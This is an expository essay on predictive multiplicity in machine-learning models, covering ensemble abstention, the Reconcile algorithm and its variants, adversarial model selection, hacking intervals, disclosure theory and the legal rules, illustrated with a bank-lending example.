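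The test needs a fair number of models. Even if five models agree unanimously, five coin tosses would all land on the same side 6.25% of the time, so an ensemble of five abstains on everything. Ten models need a majority of at least nine, and 20 need at least 15. Black and colleagues compared 24 single models, and then 24 ensembles, on each of several datasets:

| Dataset | Cases on which some single models conflict | Abstentions with 10 models | Abstentions with 20 models |
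| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |

No two ensembles gave conflicting answers in any of these tests. But on the German credit dataset, ensembles of ten models were right only 57.6% of the time when abstentions counted as errors, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary vote.

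The guarantee assumes that the n models are a random draw from all the models the training process could produce. Someone who trains 500 models and records only their ten favourites breaks that assumption, and the votes would not show it. Taking the random seeds from a public source would prevent this selection.

Somebody also has to decide the cases that the models leave undecided. These are the cases in which the bank could have chosen a model for the answer it gave, so if the bank's own staff decide them after seeing the votes, the bank regains most of the freedom it gave up. With ten models on the German credit dataset, this would affect 29% of applicants. List and Pettit describe appointing an authority to settle a group's contradictions, subject to appeal. For a bank, the authority could be an outside reviewer who doesn't know which answer the bank prefers.

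A fixed default takes less work, but it can have the same effect as a worst-case rule. If the default is refusal, the bank refuses every applicant on whom its models disagree. A random draw from a public seed has no built-in bias toward refusal and gives the applicant a chance. When nobody has to act on a forecast immediately, the bank can report that its models disagree.

### Editing the models until they agree

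Averaging and voting don't change the underlying models, so anyone who uses a single model's answer instead of the combined one still has to choose which model to use. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) reduce disagreement by changing the models' answers, using three methods separately or together.

**Outlier correction** finds past cases where the models' average prediction strongly contradicts the known outcome. In the training data, it flips these outcomes, and the developer can then retrain the models. In the validation data, it replaces each one with the models' average probability for that case.

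**Local patching** compares each new case with similar validation cases. If a model's errors on those cases are mostly in one direction, the method shifts the model's answer in the other direction, unless the same shift would worsen the Brier score on the similar cases.

**Pairwise reconciliation**, which builds on an earlier method called Reconcile, takes the two models that differ most and collects the validation cases in which one exceeds the other by more than a set margin. The model with the worse Brier score on those cases gets a correction of

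λ × (observed frequency − its mean answer) + (1 − λ) × (mean answer of all models − its mean answer),

where λ is between 0 and 1. The correction stands only if it improves that model's Brier score by a set amount, and it then also applies to new cases in which the same two models differ in the same direction. Take the bank's applicants with a steady salary and a recent move. The address model gives them 50%, which scores worse than the salary model's 90%. With λ at one half, the correction is ½ × 30 + ½ × 20 = 25 points, and the address model's answer becomes 75%.

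Haghighat and colleagues kept the 25 models with the best validation scores on each of four datasets, two of them from the Folktables collection. They counted two models as disagreeing on a case if their probabilities differed by more than five percentage points. The table shows relative changes from a plain average of the unedited models.

| Dataset | Disagreement, pairwise only | Accuracy, pairwise only | Disagreement, all three | Accuracy, all three |
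| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | −99.7% | +0.28% | −98.8% | +0.25% |
| COMPAS | −99.8% | −0.73% | −99.0% | −0.74% |
| Folktables, mobility | −90.5% | +0.99% | −87.7% | +0.91% |
| Folktables, travel time | −96.1% | +2.58% | −95.6% | +2.42% |

These figures are averages over pairs of models, but someone selecting an answer needs only the highest or the lowest one. The gap between those two shrank less, by 70–90% with pairwise reconciliation. This still removed most of the room for selection, with almost no loss of accuracy.

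The other two methods are harder to recommend. Outlier correction can produce agreement by removing evidence. If an unusual applicant really repaid, flipping that outcome teaches the models that similar applicants default. Local patching on its own reduced disagreement by only 19–40% and lowered accuracy on all four datasets. Haghighat and colleagues think this may be because it used just five neighbours per case.

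The patching formula can also overshoot, because it averages only the errors in the more common direction. Both of the bank's models predict a 50% chance of repayment for applicants with no steady salary and a recent move, but 20% of them repaid. The prediction was 50 points too high for the four fifths who did not repay, so the patch subtracts 50 points and leaves 0%. This improves the group's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20, so the patch passes its check, but a prediction of 20% would have scored 0.16.

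The study's measure of local error, the average absolute gap between an answer and the outcomes of similar cases, doesn't detect this. For the same group, the answer of 0% scores 0.20, while the correct answer of 20% scores 0.32, which is worse. That probably explains why plain majority voting, which pushes answers towards 0% and 100%, seemed to reduce local error on Adult by 24%.

Pairwise reconciliation has seven adjustable settings, including the margin and λ. If a bank could tune them after seeing an application, it could again choose the answer, so it has to finish the edits, or at least commit to the procedure and its data, before the first query arrives.

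## Settling the disagreement with data

Pairwise reconciliation builds on Reconcile, an algorithm that Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) introduced in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. They use it to argue that when two parties agree on the data but their models disagree substantially, at least one of the models can be improved. If so, an actor with two conflicting models cannot claim that the evidence leaves the choice open, because the actor can use past outcomes to show that at least one model is wrong and to correct it.

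### The argument

Nobody can observe a single applicant's chance of repaying, but anyone can count repayments in a large group. The argument uses the disagreement itself to find the right group:

1. Choose a margin ε and collect the cases on which the two models differ by more than ε. Let α be their share of all cases.
2. Split these cases by which model is higher. At least one of the two groups contains α/2 of all cases or more.
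3. Within that group, the same model is always higher by more than ε, so the models' average forecasts also differ by more than ε.
4. The group has only one observed rate, which cannot be within ε/2 of both averages. At least one model is therefore off by ε/2 or more.
5. Adding the missing amount to that model's forecasts for the group lowers its Brier score by the group's share of all cases times the squared error. This is at least αε²/8.

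The split in step 2 is necessary. The bank's salary and address models disagree about 50 of the 100 past applicants, but both average 70% over those 50, so comparing their averages would show no difference between the models.

### One round of Reconcile

The algorithm repeats the argument until little disagreement remains:

1. Find the disputed cases. If they make up less than a chosen share α, stop.
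2. Split them by which model is higher.
3. For each model in each group, subtract the average forecast from the observed rate. Square the result and multiply it by the group's share of all cases.
4. Pick the model and group with the largest product, breaking ties arbitrarily.
5. Round that model's error to a fixed grid, add it to the model's forecasts for the group, and start again.

With a margin of five percentage points and α at 5%, the bank starts from these groups:

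| Disputed applicants | Number | Repaid | Salary model | Address model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady salary, recently moved | 25 | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| No steady salary, long at one address | 25 | 80% | 50% | 90% |

For the recent movers, the salary model is 10 points too high and the address model is 30 points too low. Correcting these errors would lower the salary model's Brier score by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025 and the address model's by 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225. The other group mirrors this one, so two corrections tie for the largest reduction. If the algorithm raises the address model's forecast for recent movers from 50% to 80%, that model's Brier score falls from 0.17 to 0.1475, leaving rounding aside.

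After three more rounds, both models give 80% to all 50 disputed applicants, and both have a Brier score of 0.145. The bank's cut-off is 75%, so it now lends to all of them whichever model it uses.

Both models still forecast a 50% chance of repayment for applicants with neither advantage, though only 20% of them repaid. Reconcile never changes a forecast on which the models agreed from the start, so it cannot correct an error they share. Roth and colleagues accept this limit and guarantee only that the models will agree, not that their forecasts will be correct.

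### What the theorem guarantees

Rounding can cost up to half of the improvement in a round, so each round lowers one model's Brier score by at least αε²/16. Because a Brier score cannot fall below zero, the number of rounds is at most

(B₁ + B₂) × 16 ÷ (αε²),

where B₁ and B₂ are the starting scores. For the bank this limit is 43,520 rounds, though four were enough. When the algorithm stops, the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the data.

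The number of past cases needed for the result to hold for new cases grows roughly in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), and it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much is recorded about each person. Roth and colleagues consider this remarkably little data, since estimating the observed rate in just one group of share α takes a number of cases proportional to 1/(αε²).

With a margin of 20 points and α at 5%, the theorem's formula requires about 57 million cases for 95% confidence that the models will disagree on less than 10% of the population. That figure is for the worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice. But a bank with a few thousand past loans can't rely on the theorem, and should check the agreement on data it held back from the procedure.

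### Where the premises fail

Reconcile stops when the share of cases on which two models disagree falls below α, but someone who picks a model for its answer may need it to differ on only one case. Marx and colleagues built a classifier that reversed one person's prediction and changed almost nobody else's, and Reconcile would leave that classifier unchanged. In the earlier example of 1,000 models that are each wrong about a different person, any two models disagree about only 0.2% of people. Every pair therefore passes, but someone who has all the models can still reverse any person's prediction by choosing which model to use.

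Roth and colleagues illustrate this problem with Kasey, a man among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or giving Kasey the more favourable forecast, since either is practical when such cases are rare. A bank would have to choose one of these remedies beforehand, because otherwise it could give its friends the more favourable forecast and send strangers to the panel.

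A bank cannot observe the repayment rate of applicants it refused. Data from comparable groups can sometimes fill this kind of gap. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to treatment effects by comparing treated and untreated people with similar characteristics, since nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. There is no such comparison group for the wildfire estimates for a pre-industrial climate.

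The disagreement must be settled on cases that neither model was trained on. A model that has memorised its training cases will match their observed rates even if it does badly on new ones, so Reconcile would correct the other model instead. If a model was chosen for its score on some data, reusing that data here creates a similar bias in its favour.

A bank that had to reconcile each model with many others could run out of fresh data. Roth and colleagues propose attaching one reserved dataset to a model and letting anyone contest the model by naming a group. The procedure corrects the model if the group is large enough and its average forecast is far enough from its observed rate. It adds random noise to these checks so challengers cannot gradually tailor their groups to quirks of the reserved data. The number of challenges one dataset can support grows exponentially with its size. However,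 the dataset must be larger, because its required size now grows with 1/ε⁶ instead of 1/ε².

The outcome can depend on which population the data come from. Suppose that 80% of recent movers with a steady salary repaid at one branch and 55% at another. Data from the first branch would raise the address model's forecast from 50% to 80%, and data from the second would lower the salary model's from 90% to 55%. If the cut-off for approval is 75%, whoever picks the branch also decides whether the loan is approved. Even a dataset that both sides accept can leave out part of the population, and the models may still disagree about many of those people.

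The argument also requires the parties to accept a different kind of model, because the address model plus a list of corrections no longer uses only the address. To apply a correction to a new applicant, the bank must run both original models and check how far apart their predictions are, so it has to keep both. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training a single interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions, but that model then needs its own testing.

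### Questions that arise only once

Reconcile works for loans, even though each loan happens only once, because a bank has many similar ones. It is harder to apply to a question like whether a particular central bank governor will resign this year, because the parties first have to agree on what counts as a similar question.

The parties could pool all the forecasting questions on which one model gave a much higher probability than the other. Comparing those probabilities with how often the events happened would show which model was further off on average, and the same correction would apply to the forecast about the governor. But a party could reasonably object that results about elections and product launches are weak evidence about a governor.

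Small differences also take many questions to settle. If two forecasters are five percentage points apart, each is 2.5 points from the midpoint. For that distance to equal two standard errors of the observed rate, we need about 1,600 settled questions on which the same forecaster gave the higher probability. The test that found three language models about equally accurate had 144 settled questions in all.

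If a question has no accepted comparison group, there is no observed rate and the theorem doesn't apply. The data may then never rule out either forecast, and the actor is as free to choose between them as before.

### Reconcile on real data

Behzad and colleagues wrote the first implementation and ran it 4,517 times on five datasets, including COMPAS, Adult and German credit. They made pairs of models by using different model types, different people or different features. The two models in a pair had to have Brier scores within 0.05 of each other and predictions more than 20 points apart on at least 5% of cases.

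Every run finished within seven rounds, while the theoretical limits averaged about 2,800. On test data, the share of cases with a gap above 20 points fell to zero in nearly every run, and Brier scores generally improved. These results are much better than the theorem guarantees, but the conditions were favorable. A difference of 0.05 is large for models that score around 0.17, so some of the improvement may come from repairing a clearly weaker model. With a 20-point margin, two models can also count as agreeing when one gives an applicant 65% and the other 80%.

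They also applied Reconcile to whole sets of models by reconciling two models, keeping one of the results, reconciling it with the next model, and so on. When they replaced models in the set with random guessers, the final model stayed accurate until almost none of the real models were left, whereas two or three guessers could spoil a majority vote. That would help against an actor who pads a committed set with poor models.

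The evidence for this comes from the experiment, because the bound in the accompanying proof is too loose to help. The proof guarantees that after two models are reconciled, neither scores more than 4ε + 3α worse than the better one. With the settings used, that margin is 0.95, while always predicting 50% gives a score of only 0.25.

The order of the models affected the result. On the Adult dataset, one order gave a final error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. Someone who can try several orders after seeing a query therefore has another way to look for an answer that suits them.

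### Agreement that makes decisions worse

Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, show that two models can come to agree, and become more accurate, while their decisions get worse. Their example has two equally common kinds of case. With one choice of numbers, and a yes for any forecast above 50%, it looks like this:

| Case | True probability | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 after Reconcile |
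| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 100% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Model 2's forecast is higher in both cases, so they form one group. The observed rate is 50%, which equals model 2's average forecast, while model 1's average is 30%. If the margin is below 20 points, Reconcile adds 20 points to each of model 1's forecasts, which makes the two models identical. Model 1's Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.36. However, model 1 originally predicted no in both cases and was right about the first, and after the update it is wrong about both.

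Their alternative, ReDCal, looks for cases in which the models lead to different decisions. In the example, this happens only in the first case. Model 2's forecast of 60% is further from the truth than model 1's 40%, so ReDCal lowers it to 0%. Both models then lead to a decision of no in both cases, and each is right half the time. In general, ReDCal also adjusts the corrected model separately for each decision it recommends, so that its forecasts match the observed outcomes in the cases where it recommends that decision.

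Du and colleagues tested both methods on pairs of neural networks that classify photographs or skin lesions. Reconcile sometimes raised the average loss from decisions on test data, while ReDCal lowered it, though Reconcile improved the Brier score more. ReDCal also requires the possible decisions and the loss from each mistake as inputs, so a bank using it would have to record its cut-off before reconciling.

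Calibrating each model separately for its decisions isn't enough either. The bank's salary and address models are already calibrated this way. Each is right on average about the applicants the bank would accept using that model and about those it would refuse, yet the two models lead to opposite decisions on half of all applicants.

### An opponent chosen for its answer

Roth and colleagues assume that both parties are trying in good faith to estimate probabilities. Chou and colleagues tested what happens when one party picks its model to reverse a particular decision. They chose a reference model on half the validation data, kept every model within 1% of its Brier score, and ran Reconcile on the other half. The margin was five points, and the procedure stopped when at most 2% of cases were in dispute, when no correction helped, or after 500 rounds.

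For each person, the chosen partner was the model that contradicted the reference decision with the most extreme probability. The result was compared with the average over all models in the set. After reconciliation, a decision counted as reversed if both models contradicted the original reference decision, and as disputed if the two still disagreed.

| Dataset | Reversed, chosen partner | Reversed, arbitrary partner | Disputed, chosen partner | Disputed, arbitrary partner |
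| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELOC | 6.5% | 1.07% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| COMPAS | 30.99% | 7.52% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Adult | 8.55% | 1.27% | 71.1% | 16.2% |
| German credit | 41.85% | 19.88% | 7.7% | 3.8% |

These percentages appear to be shares of the people whose decision some model in the set could reverse, not of everyone tested. In the main experiment on the Adult dataset, models within the same tolerance could reverse only 4.6% of all decisions, so the 71.1% can hardly be a share of everyone tested.

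When the actor chose the partner model, Reconcile restored the reference decision for about 75% of these people on HELOC, 54% on COMPAS, 50% on German credit and 20% on Adult. It took away much of the actor's power on the first three datasets but little on Adult. Some of the remaining reversals may be correct, since the reference model also makes mistakes.

Part of the chosen partner's advantage arises because many arbitrary partners already agreed with the reference model about the person, so there was no reversal to preserve. Chou and colleagues include these partners deliberately, because finding a model that disagrees is part of what the actor gains by searching. The ratios, such as 6.1 to 1 on HELOC, therefore don't measure how much better a chosen model survives than another model that also reversed the decision.

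An extreme forecast is also hard to correct through a group average. Suppose the reference model gives an applicant 40% and the chosen partner gives 80%. Across the disputed group, the partner's forecasts average 60%, but the observed rate is 45%. Reconcile subtracts 15 points from each of the partner's forecasts in the group, which leaves this applicant at 65%, still above a 50% cut-off. If few other cases remain in dispute, the procedure stops there.

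The stopping rule may explain the result on Adult. If 4.6% of people could have their decisions reversed, a procedure that allows predictors to differ on 2% of cases can leave a large share of those decisions unsettled. Forecasts of 48% and 52% also count as agreement under a five-point margin, even though they lead to opposite decisions.

A real actor might do better than the partners in the experiment, which were chosen before Reconcile was run. Someone with access to the data could first try the procedure with every available model, then present the one whose answer remains after reconciliation.

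### Reconciling the whole set beforehand

An actor can pick an opposing model for a particular person only if it reconciles the models after the query arrives. If it has already reconciled its whole committed set, it can choose only among the corrected models.

Behzad and colleagues measured the average gap between the highest and lowest forecasts for each case before and after such a procedure. When they passed the models through Reconcile one after another and kept a corrected model from each step, the gap shrank by about 20 percentage points. Keeping only the final model would leave nothing to select from.

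Correcting a model against one partner can renew its disagreement with another, so the procedure has to return to earlier pairs. It will still end, because every correction lowers some model's Brier score on the same data. But agreement between pairs doesn't rule out selection if the actor keeps the whole set. Suppose the set contains a reference model and 11 others, each of which disagrees with the reference model on just under 1% of cases, and always on different cases. Every pair can then pass a 2% disagreement threshold, yet by choosing which model to use in each case, the actor could change nearly 11% of the reference model's answers.

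As with the other settings, the actor has to fix the order of the models in advance. Haghighat and colleagues start with the pair that disagrees most, which leaves the actor less room to choose a convenient order. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) aims to avoid the procedure by using models that approximately agree once they are trained.

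## Publishing every model's answer

An actor could publish the answer from every committed model. Naming one model in advance, averaging the models, or reconciling them would instead give the audience a single answer. If the bank published every answer, it would send its friend and the stranger the same letter, giving 90% from the salary model and 50% from the address model, and could not choose which model's answer to give each of them. With many models, it might publish only the lowest and highest answers. That is shorter but omits how many models gave each answer. For example, four models at 30% and one at 70% have the same range as one at 30% and four at 70%.

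Publishing every model's answer suits forecasts and expert advice, where somebody else makes the decision. A bank that lends when the predicted chance of repayment is at least 75% still needs a rule for an applicant who gets 90% from one model and 50% from another.

### What a reader gains

In the two-coin example, each model gives 70% for heads and 30% for tails on its own coin, while the true probability is 90%, 50% or 10%. A reader with a record of past cases can learn how often the event followed each combination of answers. How well readers do depends on what the actor tells them:

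| What the reader has | Reader's estimates | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One honest model's answer | 70%, 30% | 0.21 |
| The higher answer, rule unknown | 70%, 30% | 0.21 |
| The higher answer, rule known | 63%, 10% | 0.197 |
| Both answers, averaged | 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.19 |
| Both answers and the past record | 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.17 |

A reader who knows the rule can correct for the upward bias. That reader also learns more than someone given one model's unselected answer, because if the higher answer is 30%, both coins must show tails. Much of the harm therefore comes from concealing the selection.

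However, a reader who knows that the actor selects must also know whether it reported the higher or the lower answer. If it reports the higher answer on half the queries and the lower one on the rest, a reader who can't tell them apart is back at 0.21. A reader with both answers doesn't need to know what the actor wants, and even one who averages them does better than an expert who corrects the selected answer.

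### Hacking intervals and multiverse analysis

Scientists face a version of this problem when they analyse data, since many defensible methods may each give a different result. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018) proposes that researchers report a "hacking interval", which runs from the smallest to the largest result that a reasonable analyst could get from the same data. The paper uses "hacking" to mean honest work on difficult choices.

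The interval comes in two versions. For a prescriptively constrained interval, the researcher lists the acceptable choices, such as which cases to drop, and computes the result under all of them. A tethered interval needs no list. It admits any model f in a class F whose loss on the data is at most a limit θ:

[ min t(f), max t(f) ] over all f in F with L(f) ≤ θ.

Here t(f) is the result of interest. If that is one person's predicted probability, the tethered interval is that person's viable prediction range.

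As an example, Coker and colleagues simulated 500 people, about half of whom received a treatment with a true effect of 2. The best-fitting linear model put the effect at 2.16. When they allowed any linear model whose squared error was at most 10% above the minimum, the effect ranged from 1.52 to 2.80. For linear regression the ends have a simple formula,

best estimate ± √( V × (θ − S) ),

where S is the smallest achievable squared error and V depends on how the treatment relates to the other variables. The width grows with the square root of the tolerance, so a tolerance of 1% would give about 1.96 to 2.36. At about 0.8%, the interval would match an ordinary 95% confidence interval. To report no effect at all, an analyst would have to accept more than twice the minimum error.

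Publishing the range can also strengthen a conclusion. Coker and colleagues describe a study of smoking and bone fractures that considered every reasonable way of pairing smokers with similar non-smokers. With at least 30 pairs in which only one person had a fracture, the least favourable pairing still gave a p-value of 0.003, so the result was statistically significant whichever reasonable pairing an analyst chose.

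Multiverse analysis, which Chou and colleagues list among the possible remedies for selection, also reports the results between the two ends. The analyst runs every defensible combination of data and method and publishes all the results. With seven language models and five sets of instructions for labelling texts, for example, readers would see 35 results. They could check how many show a significant difference and whether a single model accounts for it. The analyst still decides which combinations are defensible. Coker and colleagues concede that their prescriptive intervals have the same limitation, because researchers must justify the range instead of a single specification.

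### When readers can infer what is missing

If readers are suspicious enough, an actor may publish everything without being forced to. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who has several verifiable facts about a product and can hide them but not misstate them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters. The proof is short:

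1. The salesman never chooses a report that makes the buyer expect lower quality than full disclosure would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low.
2. A buyer who understands how the salesman chooses his reports is right on average.
3. An estimate that is never too low and is right on average must always be right.

Grossman (1981) made essentially the same argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

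Suppose the coin actor may show one answer or both, and the reader knows that there are two models and that the actor wants the event to look likely. When both models give 70%, the actor shows both, because the reader will then infer 90%. An actor who shows only one 70% must be hiding a 30%, so the reader infers 50%. If the actor shows only a 30%, the other answer must also be 30%, and the reader infers 10%. The reader does as well as if the actor were required to publish both answers, with a Brier score of 0.17.

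Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. With two coin models and time for one answer, the buyer corresponds to the reader who corrects 70% to 63%.

All of this depends on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests studying a salesman whose number of facts is random and impossible to verify, but doesn't pursue it. In the coin example, suppose half of all actors have both models, half have only one, and readers can't tell them apart. A reader who sees only a 70% is equally likely to be dealing with an actor who has one model, in which case the event happens 70% of the time, or with an actor who is hiding a 30%, in which case it happens 50% of the time. The reader therefore settles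 on 60%, so the actor who hides an answer gains 10 points and the honest actor with one model loses 10.

A public record of the committed set solves this because readers can see how many answers to expect. It also helps the actor. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, 2026) study a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and disclose only some of the outcomes. They show that if the audience is uncertain enough about how many more the sender can run, and the sender would gain from hiding outcomes, it does worse than if it could bind itself to the announced experiment. An actor that publishes every answer therefore has a reason to prove that it did.

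Real audiences are less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports that in laboratory experiments with one relevant attribute, senders often withhold bad news and receivers remain too optimistic about what is missing. But *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions in an experiment where senders picked verifiable evidence from a larger pool. Still, requiring every model's answer to be published is safer than relying on readers to ask what they haven't been shown.

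### When selected evidence beats random evidence

A reader who knows about the selection can learn more from the higher of two answers than from a single answer chosen at random. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out when this happens by comparing the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of random results. Which set is more informative depends on the distribution of the errors. A 2018 version of the paper shows that, when each result is the truth plus an independent error, selection always helps the reader if the errors follow a normal distribution and always hurts if they follow an exponential one.

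The variances give an idea of why. Suppose the errors have a variance of 1 and the reader sees the higher of two results. With normal errors, that result is too high by 0.56 on average, but its variance is only 0.68, because very large errors are rare and the highest results lie close together. Subtracting 0.56 therefore gives a better estimate than a single result chosen at random. With exponential errors, the variance rises to 1.25, because the distribution has a long upper tail and the highest results are spread out. With Gumbel errors, the variance stays at 1.

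Selection can also hurt in the coin example. Suppose the event has a 90% chance if both coins show heads and a 10% chance otherwise. A calibrated model that receives one coin gives 50% for heads and 10% for tails, and has a Brier score of 0.17. If two models each receive a different coin and only the higher answer is published, that answer is 50% in three cases out of four. A reader who knows this rule and adjusts for it can reach 0.197 at best, which is worse than the score of either model alone. A reader who has both answers can reach 0.09.

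Readers are generally worse off when they are unsure of the size of the original sample. With Gumbel errors, selection from a known number of results does not harm the reader, but any uncertainty about that number does. Di Tillio and colleagues found that when errors were normal and the researcher was equally likely to have had one result or two, the reader often still did better than with a random result, but not if the reader was already strongly inclined to accept the researcher's claim.

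These results don't favour selection over publication. A reader who has every answer can always work out which one the actor would have selected, so the extra answers can't leave a reader who knows how to use them worse off.

### What the law requires

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act already supports disclosure. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and essential services, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". In their reading, Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV require providers to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. If equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about someone, arguably none of them is reliable for that person, however accurate they are overall. Providers, the firms that develop a system, should therefore search for conflicting models and report the conflicts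 to deployers, the organisations that use it.

This is an interpretation of the text, its context and its purpose, and no court had ruled on it when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote. At that time, most of the provisions on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, and a package of amendments was still going through the legislature. Their proposal would also still allow selection among models, because a bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer. It could meet the recommendation by informing itself, and the applicant might never hear of the second model.

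Outside the EU, too, the law mostly asks about the model that was used. The survey by Chou and colleagues, which found no duty to pre-register models, covers ten settings, from insurance to peer-reviewed research. A few entries show the variety:

| Setting | Rule | What others can obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer credit, US | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Documentation |
| Hiring, New York City | Local Law 144 | Documentation; sometimes test queries |
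| High-risk AI, EU | AI Act | Documentation; sometimes the model and its training data |
| Bail and sentencing, Idaho | State code | The model and its training data |
| Bank risk models, US | Federal guidance SR 26-2 | Nothing beyond the bank's own review |

Courts sometimes go further than the written rules. In five of the eight rulings on DNA analysis software, the parties got access to the source code. But the source code of one model doesn't show what another model would have returned for the same case. Chou and colleagues searched with a language model and then checked the results by hand, so they may have missed some rules.

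### The costs

The most obvious drawback is confusion. In the coin example, two answers of 70% mean that the event has a 90% chance, which few readers would guess without the past record. Agreement can also mislead. For the bank's applicants with no steady salary and a recent move, both models give the same answer, so the published range would have no width, even though both are 30 points too high.

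Wide ranges give people a reason to dismiss any forecast they dislike. If an analyst published every wildfire model's estimate, a defendant could quote the lowest and a plaintiff the highest, so the audience would do the selecting instead of the analyst. Wide ranges are not rare. Coker and colleagues examined ten people with the highest possible COMPAS risk score, some chosen because of press coverage. For nine of them, models within 5% of the minimum loss could predict either that the person would reoffend or that they would not. To limit such selective use, an analyst can publish all the answers but present one as the main answer, using a documented rule for selecting or aggregating them.

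A duty to publish might also lead actors to build fewer models. In an example from Di Tillio and colleagues, a researcher pays for evidence only if allowed to show the better of two results. The reader prefers to allow this selection, because under a strict rule the researcher would produce nothing and the reader would need an expensive alternative source.

Finally, an actor who wants to discredit unwelcome forecasts can pad the committed set with odd models, even if every model must pass a performance test. Suppose the reference model has a Brier score of 0.170 on 10,000 people, and the tolerance is 1%. A copy with the predictions for 28 people who repaid changed from 80% to 20% would still pass. A hundred such copies, each with changed predictions for a different 28 people, would widen the published range for 2,800 people to 20–80%. A reader with the full list would see 100 answers of 80%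 and one of 20% for each of them, and could discount the exception. The models on the full list still need to be grouped by family, as they do for averaging, or near-copies of a favoured model could make its answer look like a consensus.
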